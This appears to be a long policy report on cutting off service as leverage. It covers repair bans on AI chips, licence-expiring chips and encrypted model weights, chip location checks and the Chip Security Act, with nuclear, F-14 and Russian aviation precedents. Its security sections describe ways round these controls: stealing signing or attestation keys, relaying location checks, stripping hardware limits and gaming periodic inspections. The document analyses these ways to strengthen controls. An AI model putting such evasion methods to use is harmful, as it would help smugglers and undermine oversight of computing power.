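A stock that loses 9% of its chips a year takes more than seven years to halve. Long before then, its owner will have fallen behind because newer chips are better. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the speed and memory of Nvidia's data-centre chips have been growing at "impressive rates". In 2025, traders told Reuters that Chinese demand was moving to the newer B200, although a server with eight of them cost more than 3 million yuan.

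If new chips double in speed every two years, then in three years the latest will be 2.8 times as fast as today's. A company that buys 10,000 chips today and can never buy again would by then have 35% of the computing power of a rival that always has 10,000 of the latest, even if nothing had broken. At the 9% failure rate, it would have 33% with decent repairs and 27% with none. Losing access to new chips therefore lowers its relative computing power by 65 percentage points, and losing access to repair lowers it by six more.

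A ban on repairing AI chips therefore adds little to a ban on selling them if the aim is to keep a rival behind. It would matter more if the aim were to take away a capability the rival already has. Chips that can train a dangerous model this year can still train it in three years, even if they are outdated by then. Their number will fall only as they break, which happens slowly, and the repair shops slow the loss further.

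### Where a service ban would hurt first

Service matters most in the factories, because their machines need constant adjustment and work to much finer tolerances than a repair shop does. A ban would probably affect each kind of equipment differently:

| Equipment | Likely effect of losing the maker's service | When it would become serious | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | A small share goes out of use each year | Many years, with repair shops | Meta's failure count and the repair trade |
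| Etching and deposition machines | Worn parts lower the yield until local parts arrive | Weeks to months | YMTC's experience since 2022 |
| Inspection and measuring machines | Faults go unnoticed for longer, so the factory scraps more wafers | Months | Mostly inference |
| Immersion lithography machines | Alignment drifts, then machines stop as parts run out | Months for drift, a year or more for parts | Reliability estimates, but no full cut-off |

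These timings are rough judgements, and stockpiles would lengthen all of them. American companies have already withdrawn from the advanced factories, so most of the damage involving their machines has already happened. The MATCH Act would mainly extend the withdrawal to ASML's immersion machines and Japanese equipment. For lithography, output would most likely decline over the first year or two as alignment worsens and parts run short, then partly recover if Chinese engineers learn the work. How far it would fall is unknown. The decline would hurt China badly because it expects to need several years to build its own machines, but Chinese factories are unlikely to shut down entirely.

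### The factory data that would settle it

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that people on both sides argue about chip tools without enough data. The most useful data would come from factories that lost some suppliers' engineers in 2022 but kept others. For example, American and Japanese companies both make etching machines. If a factory's American machines went from running 92% of the time to 84%, while its Japanese ones went from 92% to 90%, the withdrawal of American engineers probably reduced the American machines' running time by about six percentage points. Someone would have to check that the factory had not moved its hardest work to the Japanese machines. Yield figures for each product would show whether the wafers were also getting worse.

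The foreign-owned memory factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China could provide a second comparison. They kept their access to American suppliers after October 2022, so their output over the same months would help separate the effect of the ban from changes in demand. Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to share their figures, but analysts could learn something from prices, customs records and how quickly the companies' new products reach the market.

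How long Chinese factories can keep their lithography machines running depends on how quickly they use up each part and how many they have in store. If they use 30 light-source modules a year and hold 60, machines will start to stop after about two years, or later if the factories take modules from idle machines. The part that runs out first determines how long the machines run, even if the factories have plenty of every other part. ASML should know how many of each part it has sent, and the Dutch government has licensing records for the restricted machines. The US and Dutch governments could combine this information before deciding on a ban. Once ASML's engineers have left, it will be much harder for anyone outside China to keep the figures up to date.

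## Can a chip or model be built to stop unless its licence is renewed?

Nvidia won't service its banned chips in China, but local shops repair them and keep them running. Some researchers therefore propose building chips that would slow down or stop unless the owner renewed a digital licence every few weeks or months.

Two studies from January 2024 developed the idea. Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed "operating licenses" in *Secure, Governable Chips*, published by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, described a similar scheme called offline licensing. Both groups wanted to make export controls easier to enforce, and the RAND study suggested that the US government could exempt chips with such limits from some controls.

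### How a chip's licence would expire

The licence is a short message with a digital signature. The licensor, which could be the chipmaker or a regulator, signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. The scheme has five steps:

1. **Identity.** The maker gives each chip its own secret key, which should never leave the chip, and records the matching public key.
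2. **Licence.** The licensor writes a message that names one chip and sets an expiry date or an amount of computing, then signs it.
3. **Check.** The chip tests the signature and rejects a licence that somebody has altered or copied from another chip.
4. **Count.** A protected counter in the chip tracks the time or computing used. It can only run forwards, so the owner can't turn it back and use an old licence again.
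5. **Expiry.** When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down sharply or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

The chip does not have to be online to receive a new licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that someone could bring the licence on a physical drive, so the scheme could work even in a closed military network, if the military agreed to it.

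*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the owner of a misused chip could block a command telling it to stop, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip. If the chip is licensed, blocking messages also blocks the renewal, so the chip stops when its licence expires.

A licence can run out after a set number of calculations instead of on a set date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which a national regulator or treaty body sets each chip's quota. Suppose a licence covers 10²¹ calculations, roughly what an Nvidia H100 does in a month of heavy training. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train its largest Llama 3 model. A company with 10,000 H100s would need four licences per chip for a similar project, so the licensor could halt the work at any of three renewals. A hospital that used its chip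 an eighth as much would renew only every eight months. But an owner could save part of the quota for years, so a quota alone does not guarantee that a dangerous model will stop running by a particular date.

### Hardening the chip

According to CNAS, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the security features needed to enforce licence renewal, and iPhones use similar ones to block unauthorised apps. Nvidia's software for sharing a graphics chip among several virtual computers borrows licences from a server and slows down if it can't get one.

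These features mostly protect an owner from outsiders, but an export control has to work against the owner, who may have a laboratory and plenty of time. CNAS therefore proposes a hardened security module that would stop the chip from working unless its licence and firmware were up to date. It suggests starting with firmware updates for exported chips, then making chips that reveal tampering to an inspector, and finally chips that resist tampering without inspections. CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

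*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a later, more ambitious design, in which a separate "guarantee processor" would sit with the AI chip inside a secure enclosure and enforce rules on how the chip is used. The first part of the same project, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, suggests always allowing a basic set of safe tasks. A hospital whose licence had lapsed might still be able to run its model but not connect hundreds of chips to train a new one. The designers could also let any one of several governments renew a licence, so that a hospital in France would not depend on the US government alone. That would make it harder to cut off a user, because a user refused by one government could ask another.

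*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) sees the most distinctive use of this hardware in agreements between countries, where each side wants proof that the other is keeping to its limits. Such an agreement would need the new hardware in most of the world's AI chips. Chips already in use would remain uncovered for years, since smugglers have no reason to install a firmware update that lets someone turn off their machines.

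### Lending the key to a model

A supplier could do something similar with a model by encrypting the weights, delivering the encrypted file to the customer and keeping the key. When the customer started the model, the machine would set up a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read. The machine would then produce an attestation, a cryptographic proof from a chip of what it is and what software it runs. If the attestation showed a recognised chip running approved software, the supplier's key server would send the key, encrypted so that only the protected area could decrypt it.

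The approved software would erase the key and the decrypted weights after, say, 24 hours unless the server renewed permission. If the customer replaced this software with a version that ignored the deadline, the attestation would change and the server would withhold the key. With this arrangement, a hospital could keep patient records on its own machines and the supplier could still withdraw the model.

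Several suppliers sell the parts. Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer cloud services that release a key only to a machine that passes attestation, and Nvidia's AI chips have supported protected memory since the H100. In 2025 Google announced that customers could run its Gemini models in their own data centres on Nvidia machines with this protection. CNAS (2024) reports that in November 2023 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security demonstrated how an Intel processor's security module could restrict unauthorised use of a model. Companies mainly use this technology to keep models and data secret, so a supplier that wanted expiry would have to add it to the approved software.

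The encryption protects the weights from copying but doesn't stop a customer from misusing the model while the key is valid. If the protected area hides the customer's prompts from the supplier, the supplier may never learn of a reason to refuse renewal. A customer can also collect the model's answers and train another model on them. The method can't recover weights that someone has already published or stolen.

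The customer also physically possesses the machine. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from current server processors. With a stolen key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI models. A supplier could reasonably rely on attestation in a well-guarded commercial data centre, but not in one owned by a hostile government.

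### Checking where a chip is

Nvidia now has a tool for locating chips, called Fleet Intelligence. It announced the tool in December 2025 as software that lets customers monitor their chips, and would not say then whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool if they are outside the United States. Customers can use it to prove to US export officials which chips they have and where. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang told senators he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny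 over AI and national security*, 2026).

Fleet Intelligence uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay limits how far away a chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and gets it back signed within four milliseconds, the signal had at most two milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

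An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer. A slow network can therefore cause a false alarm but can't hide a smuggled chip. However, an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could use a computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether current chips can resist such an attack, according to the study of verification mechanisms.

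*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that suppliers could introduce delay-based checks quickly, using functions that advanced chips already have, whereas other mechanisms might need years of research to be secure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that the checks could also make it easier for honest owners to comply with export controls, because owners could prove that they had not passed chips on.

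The tool now covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. It mainly helps inspectors narrow their search. If a cloud company in Malaysia bought 5,000 chips and can prove the location of only 4,000, inspectors know to ask about the other 1,000, but those chips still work.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress may make location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Senators want to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill.

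The House committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to use techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, which probably excludes a hardened licence module because it still needs development. The mechanism would only have to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, so a chip that failed the check could keep working.

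The mechanism could be an inspection, a statement from the company, or a signal that the chip sends when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a reader with no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. An owner who knows the inspection date can bring missing chips back for the day, or borrow some. The Commerce Department could fix this in its rules without waiting for Congress.

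The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for checks that rely on the customer's cooperation.

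### Nvidia, Beijing and the kill switch

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a statement that chips should not have kill switches either, because they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He pointed to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws.

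Aarne, Fist and Withers had anticipated part of this objection. They argue that their scheme needs neither secret monitoring nor an insecure back door, since the maker would tell buyers about the licence and its terms. That openness would address a charge of deceit, but not Reber's stronger point that a single control over many machines is a target. A hacker who disabled the licensor's servers could eventually stop every chip that depended on them without touching the chips themselves.

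Beijing's reaction is also a commercial problem. The regulator questioned Nvidia before any law required tracking, so Chinese buyers would probably avoid chips with a declared off switch. People who want to deny China computing power might not mind, but it would undermine Huang's strategy of keeping customers on American technology. CNAS proposes giving chip companies access to export markets in return for the security features, but this works only if customers in those markets still want the chips, and Beijing can discourage them from buying.

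### Stolen keys and opened chips

Anyone who steals the licensor's secret key can issue valid licences to smugglers. Hackers broke into Nvidia in February 2022 and leaked certificates that it used to sign software, and criminals then signed malware with them. A licensor could make such a theft harder by splitting the power to sign among five offices and requiring any three to agree. A thief would have to break into three offices, and renewals could continue if two failed. The chips would also need a secure way to accept a replacement key after a theft.

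Physical tampering is harder to rule out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the record of hardware security features "mixed at best" and says that on-chip verification faces severe, unsolved problems. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast certain gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, and said that the chip, firmware and driver worked together to prevent removal of the limit. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit on one card. By May 2022 the mining company NiceHash had software that removed it on most of the others. A government trying to remove a licence lock would have much more money than the miners did.

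A unique key in each chip should at least stop an attacker who opens one chip from unlocking the rest. Designers could also spread thousands of small security blocks through a new chip that each check the licence, so that disabling one would achieve little. Even a breakable scheme could be useful if breaking it is expensive. Suppose a smuggled chip costs $30,000, removing the licence check costs $10,000 and the attempt ruins one chip in five. Each working chip then costs $50,000. This would deter some buyers, but probably not a government that badly wanted the chips.

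### How long should a licence last?

A chip that stops working when its licence expires could cut off its users by accident. A similar failure happened in December 2018, when a certificate expired in network software made by the Swedish company Ericsson and about 32 million people in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day.

A shorter licence stops a misuser sooner but makes an outage at the licensor more damaging. Suppose a licensor serves 100,000 chips whose licences expire on different days, and owners renew on the last day. Once a year, the licensor discovers that 1,000 chips have gone to a banned user and refuses to renew their licences. Its servers also fail for three days once a year.

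| Licence length | Misuse after discovery (chip-days) | Work lost in the outage (chip-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 500 | 250,000 |
| 7 days | 3,500 | 64,000 |
| 30 days | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 90 days | 45,000 | 5,000 |

A chip-day is one chip running for one day. With a 30-day licence, the banned user has 15 days left on average, which allows 15,000 chip-days of misuse. In the outage, a tenth of all the chips expire and lose a day and a half each on average, for a total of 15,000 chip-days of lost work. If a day of misuse is as bad as a day of lost work, 30 days is the best licence length. If misuse is nine times as bad, the best length falls to 10 days.

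Owners can protect themselves from outages by renewing early. If they renew a seven-day licence every day, they always have at least six days left, so a three-day outage doesn't stop any chips. The banned user can keep running for six or seven days after discovery, which amounts to about 6,500 chip-days of misuse. Daily renewal suits chips that are online, but a site that receives licences by courier would need longer ones.

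The spare days can keep a chip running through a breakdown in the renewal system, but they only delay the shutdown if renewal is refused. If an order like the one against Fable 5 had stopped renewals of a hospital's seven-day chip licences, the hospital would have had a week to find another system, rather than the few hours Anthropic's customers had. Any licence that gives a hospital that week would also let a smuggler keep using chips for about a week after renewals stopped.

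### Paying people to break it

CNAS recommends a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security of today's AI chips. A government could test a complete licensing scheme in a similar way, by giving each of several independent teams real chips, a year and a few million dollars. The teams should include people who repair these chips for a living as well as academic specialists.

The most useful result would be the cost of unlocking each chip after the first. If an attack cost $2 million to develop and then $500 per chip, a smuggler with 100,000 chips would pay only $520 per chip overall, so the scheme would fail against them. If every chip needed $20,000 of laboratory work, the same smuggler would have to spend about $2 billion. A team that found a way to forge licences should count as having broken the whole scheme, however much the first forgery cost.

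If a scheme relies on inspections, the organisers should mix opened chips with untouched ones and see whether inspectors can tell them apart. They should also move some chips to another country without telling the people who run the location checks.

The trial should test the licensor too. The organisers could shut down the licence servers for a consenting owner's cluster for three days without warning. They could then announce that someone had stolen the signing key, and time how long it took to replace the key on every chip. If untampered chips stopped during either exercise, no hospital should depend on the scheme yet, even if every attacker had failed.

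## What happened when service was withdrawn from reactors, aircraft and satellite terminals

No supplier has stopped an AI chip by refusing to renew its licence, so we can only guess how the user would respond. But suppliers of reactors, aircraft and satellite links have been withdrawing service for decades, with widely varying results. South Korea gave up a plutonium plant in 1976 before any supplier had cut off service, while Iran was still flying American fighters more than 40 years after the American technicians left.

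### South Korea gives up a plutonium plant

A country that buys a nuclear power station usually has to keep buying fuel for it. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, and few countries can make the fuel rods. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) counted 12 countries that made rods for the most common type of reactor, compared with 31 that had nuclear power. Used fuel contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate chemically for use in new fuel or a bomb.

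In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee began to doubt that the Americans would defend his country and started a secret weapons programme. By late 1974 his government was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified US documents, includes a report that Park had told scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977.

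Washington's leverage over South Korea came largely from a pending loan for Kori-2, which was to be the country's second American-built power reactor. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council*, a 1975 note to Henry Kissinger from two of his staff, describes how the United States planned to use that leverage. The embassy would warn Seoul that its planned reprocessing plant could endanger American nuclear help, particularly the loan. It would also offer South Korea a part in a shared reprocessing plant for East Asia, if one were ever built.

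The other suppliers cooperated. Canada was also selling South Korea a reactor, and made the sale conditional on Park ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Park ratified it in April 1975. French officials said they would not object if Seoul cancelled the plant, as long as France's Saint-Gobain got back the roughly $4 million it had spent.

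Seoul refused at first. In September 1975 its acting foreign minister said the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same thing. A month later an American official told the South Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year, enough for about three bombs. The ambassador called this "devastating" and admitted that Seoul might have to cancel. In a cable released by the National Security Archive, US officials also noted that the congressional committees concerned were unlikely to approve the credits unless Seoul cancelled the plant.

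Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the whole weapons programme that December, according to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. The History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* (2017) reports that Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that they had delivered a "knockout blow". They were too confident, because some of the weapons work continued. Lodal and Elliott had been pessimistic about the longer term because South Korea still had its reasons for wanting a bomb.

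South Korea is still a clear success for service leverage. A determined government dropped its plan within about a year, and the suppliers never had to withhold any fuel. It is harder to say how much its dependence on the reactor suppliers contributed, because South Korea also depended on American troops, and Park had good reason to fear losing more of them.

### Taiwan promises, and promises again

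Taiwan had a research reactor from Canada, of the same model that India used to make plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. American intelligence thought it could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The documents in Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, record how the United States kept Taiwan from using it that way:

- **1976.** After reports that Taiwan was trying to buy reprocessing technology, Washington protested. Taiwan promised to do no more work on reprocessing.
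- **1977.** An inspector found an opening in the reactor's fuel pond that international monitoring did not cover, so someone could have removed fuel unseen. Washington demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium and redirect its research. Taiwan agreed, and told most of the reactor's staff that the shutdown was for routine maintenance.
- **1978.** American visitors suspected a secret project to enrich uranium. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained that Washington treated his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", then gave a firmer promise.
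- **1988.** Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the nuclear research institute, disappeared while on holiday. He had been informing the Americans, who took him out of the country. US officials then found a shielded room for handling radioactive material, which broke the earlier promises. They made Taiwan dismantle it and close the reactor.

Taiwan also gave up its heavy water, which that type of reactor needs, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019).

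We have direct evidence that fuel mattered to Taiwan's decision, whereas in most cases of this kind we have to infer a government's reasons. Miller quotes an account of a 1977 meeting at which most officials said they had to accept the American terms because nuclear plants would soon produce half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. At the time Taiwan imported more than 80% of its energy, mostly oil.

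Yet Taiwan's leaders, or some of their scientists, resumed suspect nuclear work three times after promising to stop. The United States noticed because it had inspectors and spies in the country. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* calls the checks imposed in the 1970s essential to stopping the work in the late 1980s. The promise Anthropic wanted from the Pentagon was somewhat like the one Taiwan made in 1976, but with no inspectors to check it.

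### India's Tarapur plant finds other suppliers

The United States cut off the supply of enriched uranium to India's Tarapur power station, near Bombay. Under a 1963 agreement, described in the records of India's lower house, the Lok Sabha (1981), the United States was to supply the station for 30 years. India promised to use only American fuel there and to accept inspections of it.

After India's 1974 nuclear test, US fuel deliveries for the Tarapur reactors began to arrive late. In 1978 Congress passed a law denying nuclear fuel to countries that would not open all their nuclear sites to inspection, and India refused to do so. The law held up two overdue shipments and led to a fight in Congress, with accusations of "nuclear blackmail" from both sides, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India, US likely to part ways on nuclear accord*. India's government told the upper house of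 parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1982), that by July 1982 Tarapur was running at reduced power to make its fuel last.

That same month, Washington proposed that France replace it as the fuel supplier, according to a minister's later answer in the Rajya Sabha (1982). French fuel kept the plant going and removed most of the penalty. India had once received finished American fuel rods, but it learned to turn the French uranium gas into pellets and load the rods itself, according to Business India (1993).

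France stopped supplying uranium in October 1993 for the same reason as the Americans. It had joined the NPT in 1992 and now wanted inspections at every Indian nuclear site. According to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993), some Indian officials thought the announcement was a ploy to make India sign the treaty. India didn't sign, and China took over the supply in 1995. By 2022, all of Tarapur's imported fuel pellets came from Russia, according to Engineering News' *India continues with major nuclear energy development programme* (2022).

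India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, and the United States eventually changed its own policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, President George W. Bush announced in July 2005 that he would work for full civil nuclear cooperation with India.

The cut-off also weakened the supplier's claim to control fuel it had already delivered. *Business India* wrote that India had a strong legal case for reprocessing the used Tarapur fuel to extract its plutonium. A customer that accepts restrictions in return for service can argue that they no longer bind it once the service stops.

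India differed from South Korea and Taiwan. It had already tested a nuclear device, it did not rely on American troops, and the Tarapur plant was a small part of its economy. Washington also asked more of India, seeking permanent inspections of all its nuclear facilities. India had little to lose from a fuel shortage at one plant, so it was unlikely to agree.

### Does civilian supply spread the bomb or help to stop it?

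Political scientists disagree about whether selling reactors gives the seller control or just gives the buyer a head start on weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete it, especially if they faced a military threat. Even training scientists raised the odds. Besides India, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran's Nuclear Program and the Unintended Consequences of Nuclear Exports* cites North Korea, whose scientists trained in the Soviet Union, and South Africa, whose scientists trained in the United States.

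Gibbons (2019) replies in *Supply to Deny* that such studies overlook what suppliers got in return. After 1974 most major suppliers would help only countries that joined agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. In case studies of governments deciding whether to join, Gibbons finds that offering technology was an effective way to persuade them. Joining the NPT also makes it harder for a country to build a bomb later, because it has to evade inspectors or openly leave the treaty.

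In the 2017 study, Miller tested the narrower claim that having nuclear power makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The first two rows of the table cover 1954 to 2000.

| | Without nuclear power | With nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year (working reactors only) | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |
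| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| US intelligence reports that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| Years of weapons work in which the country faced US sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

The first two rows show opposite results, and both are based on very few events. Multiplying the percentages by the number of observations gives one new weapons programme among countries with working reactors and 14 among the rest. If we also count reactors under construction, three cases move to the first group, which changes the figures to four and 11 and is enough to reverse the result.

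Miller also ran nine statistical models, some of which controlled for wealth, industry and military threats, and none showed a statistically significant effect of nuclear power on seeking the bomb. In the model that counted reactors under construction and controlled for wealth and industry, having nuclear power multiplied the odds of seeking the bomb by 1.4, while having an industrial base multiplied them by about seven. Miller acknowledges that tests on such rare events can easily miss a real effect. The results are reasonable evidence against a large effect but can't rule out a modest one.

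The last two rows are better evidence for leverage, since they suggest that outsiders watch a country with nuclear power more closely and punish it more often. But watching more closely did not make the intelligence much more accurate. US agencies overestimated weapons programmes in 48% of their reports on countries with nuclear power, compared with 15% for countries without it. A supplier that can watch a customer may miss less but also raise more false alarms.

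Fuhrmann and Miller are partly measuring different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began to build a power reactor. They may have received training or a research reactor, which they could keep whatever happened later. A country with a large power station, however, needs new fuel for decades. It seems quite possible that one-off help spreads the ability to build weapons while continuing service restrains it, in which case both are right about the kind of help they studied.

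Sweden planned a nuclear industry that could also make plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s, its officials had found that reactors running on American enriched fuel made more financial sense. That fuel came with inspections, and Sweden gradually became too dependent on it to use its reactors for a bomb. France instead chose reactors that could make weapons plutonium without foreign supplies, and it built the bomb. Governments that intend to defy a supplier can avoid depending on it, so service leverage is weakest against the users who worry the supplier most.

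A supplier also loses leverage as others enter the market. Miller warns in a Belfer Center policy brief that the decline of the American nuclear industry leaves the United States less able to enforce its rules through trade. Egypt joined the NPT partly to get Western technology. It now buys from Russia and has not accepted the strictest form of inspection.

### Iran's F-14s

Before the 1979 revolution, the United States sold Iran 79 F-14 fighters, then among the most complicated aircraft in the world. American technicians did much of the maintenance, but they left during the revolution, and Washington stopped supplying parts. When Iraq invaded in September 1980, Iran had to fight with aircraft that many people had expected to be useless within months.

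Iran kept its F-14s flying throughout the eight-year war with Iraq. In February 1985, after six years without service and more than four years of fighting, about 25 of them, nearly a third of the original fleet, flew over Tehran together. The number able to fly on an ordinary day was probably lower, since air forces prepare carefully for parades.

Iranian mechanics kept their F-14s flying by stripping some to repair others, making simpler parts themselves and buying the rest through smugglers. In the Iran-Contra affair, the US government itself secretly sold Iran missiles and parts for its air defences. Parts kept reaching Iran for decades. After the US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, investigators identified military surplus sales as a possible source of parts for Iran. Congress banned the sale of F-14 parts, and the Pentagon had the retired jets shredded.

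In June 2025 Israel released footage of its strikes on F-14s parked in Iran. By then, probably few of the remaining aircraft were fit for combat, and their radar and missiles were long out of date. The cut-off partly succeeded in denying Iran the use of its F-14s, because it grounded many of them and prevented improvements to the rest. It did not make Iran change its policies, and the fleet took decades to wear out.

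### Russian airlines since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union and the United States banned the supply of aircraft, parts and maintenance to Russian airlines. Boeing and Airbus stopped support in early March. Russian airlines then had roughly 700 Western-built airliners, most of them leased from foreign companies. The EU ordered lessors to end the leases by 28 March. Russia passed a law that let the airlines put the aircraft on the Russian register, and they kept more than 400.

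Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022, 105 million in 2023 and about 111 million again in 2024. Much of the fall in 2022 came from closed airspace and lost foreign routes rather than from maintenance problems.

Russian airlines kept flying partly by stripping aircraft for parts, including a nearly new Airbus A350, Reuters reported in August 2022. They also found other suppliers. Reuters later traced at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts that reached them between May 2022 and June 2023, often through middlemen in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and China. In April 2023 Aeroflot sent an Airbus A330 for repair to Tehran, because Iran could sell repair skills it had developed during its own long cutoff.

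American prosecutors have caught some of the smugglers. In January 2026 a court in Oregon sentenced an Indian trader to 30 months in prison for conspiring to send aircraft navigation equipment to Russia. Such cases raise prices and frighten some middlemen, but seizing one part has little effect on a fleet of hundreds of aircraft.

Newer engines have been a bigger problem. The newspaper Kommersant reported that by late 2024 about half of Russia's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo aircraft were out of use, largely because of their American Pratt & Whitney engines. These engines need special inspections and parts that smugglers can't easily supply. Older aircraft are simpler, and more used parts are available for them.

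In 2025 the head of Russia's aviation agency expected airlines to retire about 230 foreign aircraft by 2030. If they started with 700, they would lose about 8% a year. That rate is close to the pessimistic estimate for AI chips in a well-run data centre, though ordinary ageing would account for some of the aircraft retirements. Russia has promised to replace the aircraft with its own airliners but has repeatedly postponed deliveries.

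The cut-off has not changed Russia's conduct in Ukraine, but the same tool brought a small concession from Belarus. In September 2025 the United States lifted sanctions on Belavia, the Belarusian state airline, so that it could buy parts for its Boeings, and Belarus released 52 prisoners. The demand was modest, the release was easy to check, and Belarus got something it could use at once.

### What passengers pay

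Counts of safety incidents on Russian airlines have risen. The German accident-data firm JACDEC recorded fewer than 40 in 2022 and more than 70 in 2023. The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, which counts more kinds of event, found about 160 in 2023 and about 200 in 2024. Some of the increase could come from journalists paying more attention, and some incidents would have happened even if service had continued. In September 2023 a Ural Airlines A320 had a hydraulic failure, but it landed in a field because the crew had decided to fly on to another airport with too little fuel.

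The worst recent crash, in July 2025, killed all 48 people on an Antonov An-24 in the Russian Far East. That aircraft was built in the Soviet Union in the 1970s, so losing Boeing's or Airbus's support can't have directly caused the crash. A shortage of modern aircraft may have kept the plane in service, but it was already very old before 2022.

From March 2022 to the end of 2025, no Airbus or Boeing flown by a Russian airline had a fatal crash. This is weak evidence that the cut-off was safe. Suppose Russian airlines normally had one fatal crash every ten years, and the cut-off doubled the rate to one every five. They would still have a 45% chance of going four years without one. If each crash killed 110 people, the doubling would cause 11 more deaths a year on average.

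The people who would die did not start the war, and many could not have prevented it. Russia's regulator is free to ground unsafe aircraft, and the airlines choose to fly them, so much of the blame lies in Moscow. But a government that withdraws maintenance can foresee that some airlines will fly anyway, and it has to count those deaths when it decides whether the ban is worth having.

Iran's passengers have faced this danger for much longer. A 2005 report prepared for the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, warned that American sanctions were putting lives at risk by denying Iran aircraft parts and repairs. The interim nuclear agreement of November 2013 allowed licensed sales of parts needed for flight safety. Russia made a similar argument to the agency in September 2025 when it asked countries to lift their restrictions on aircraft parts.

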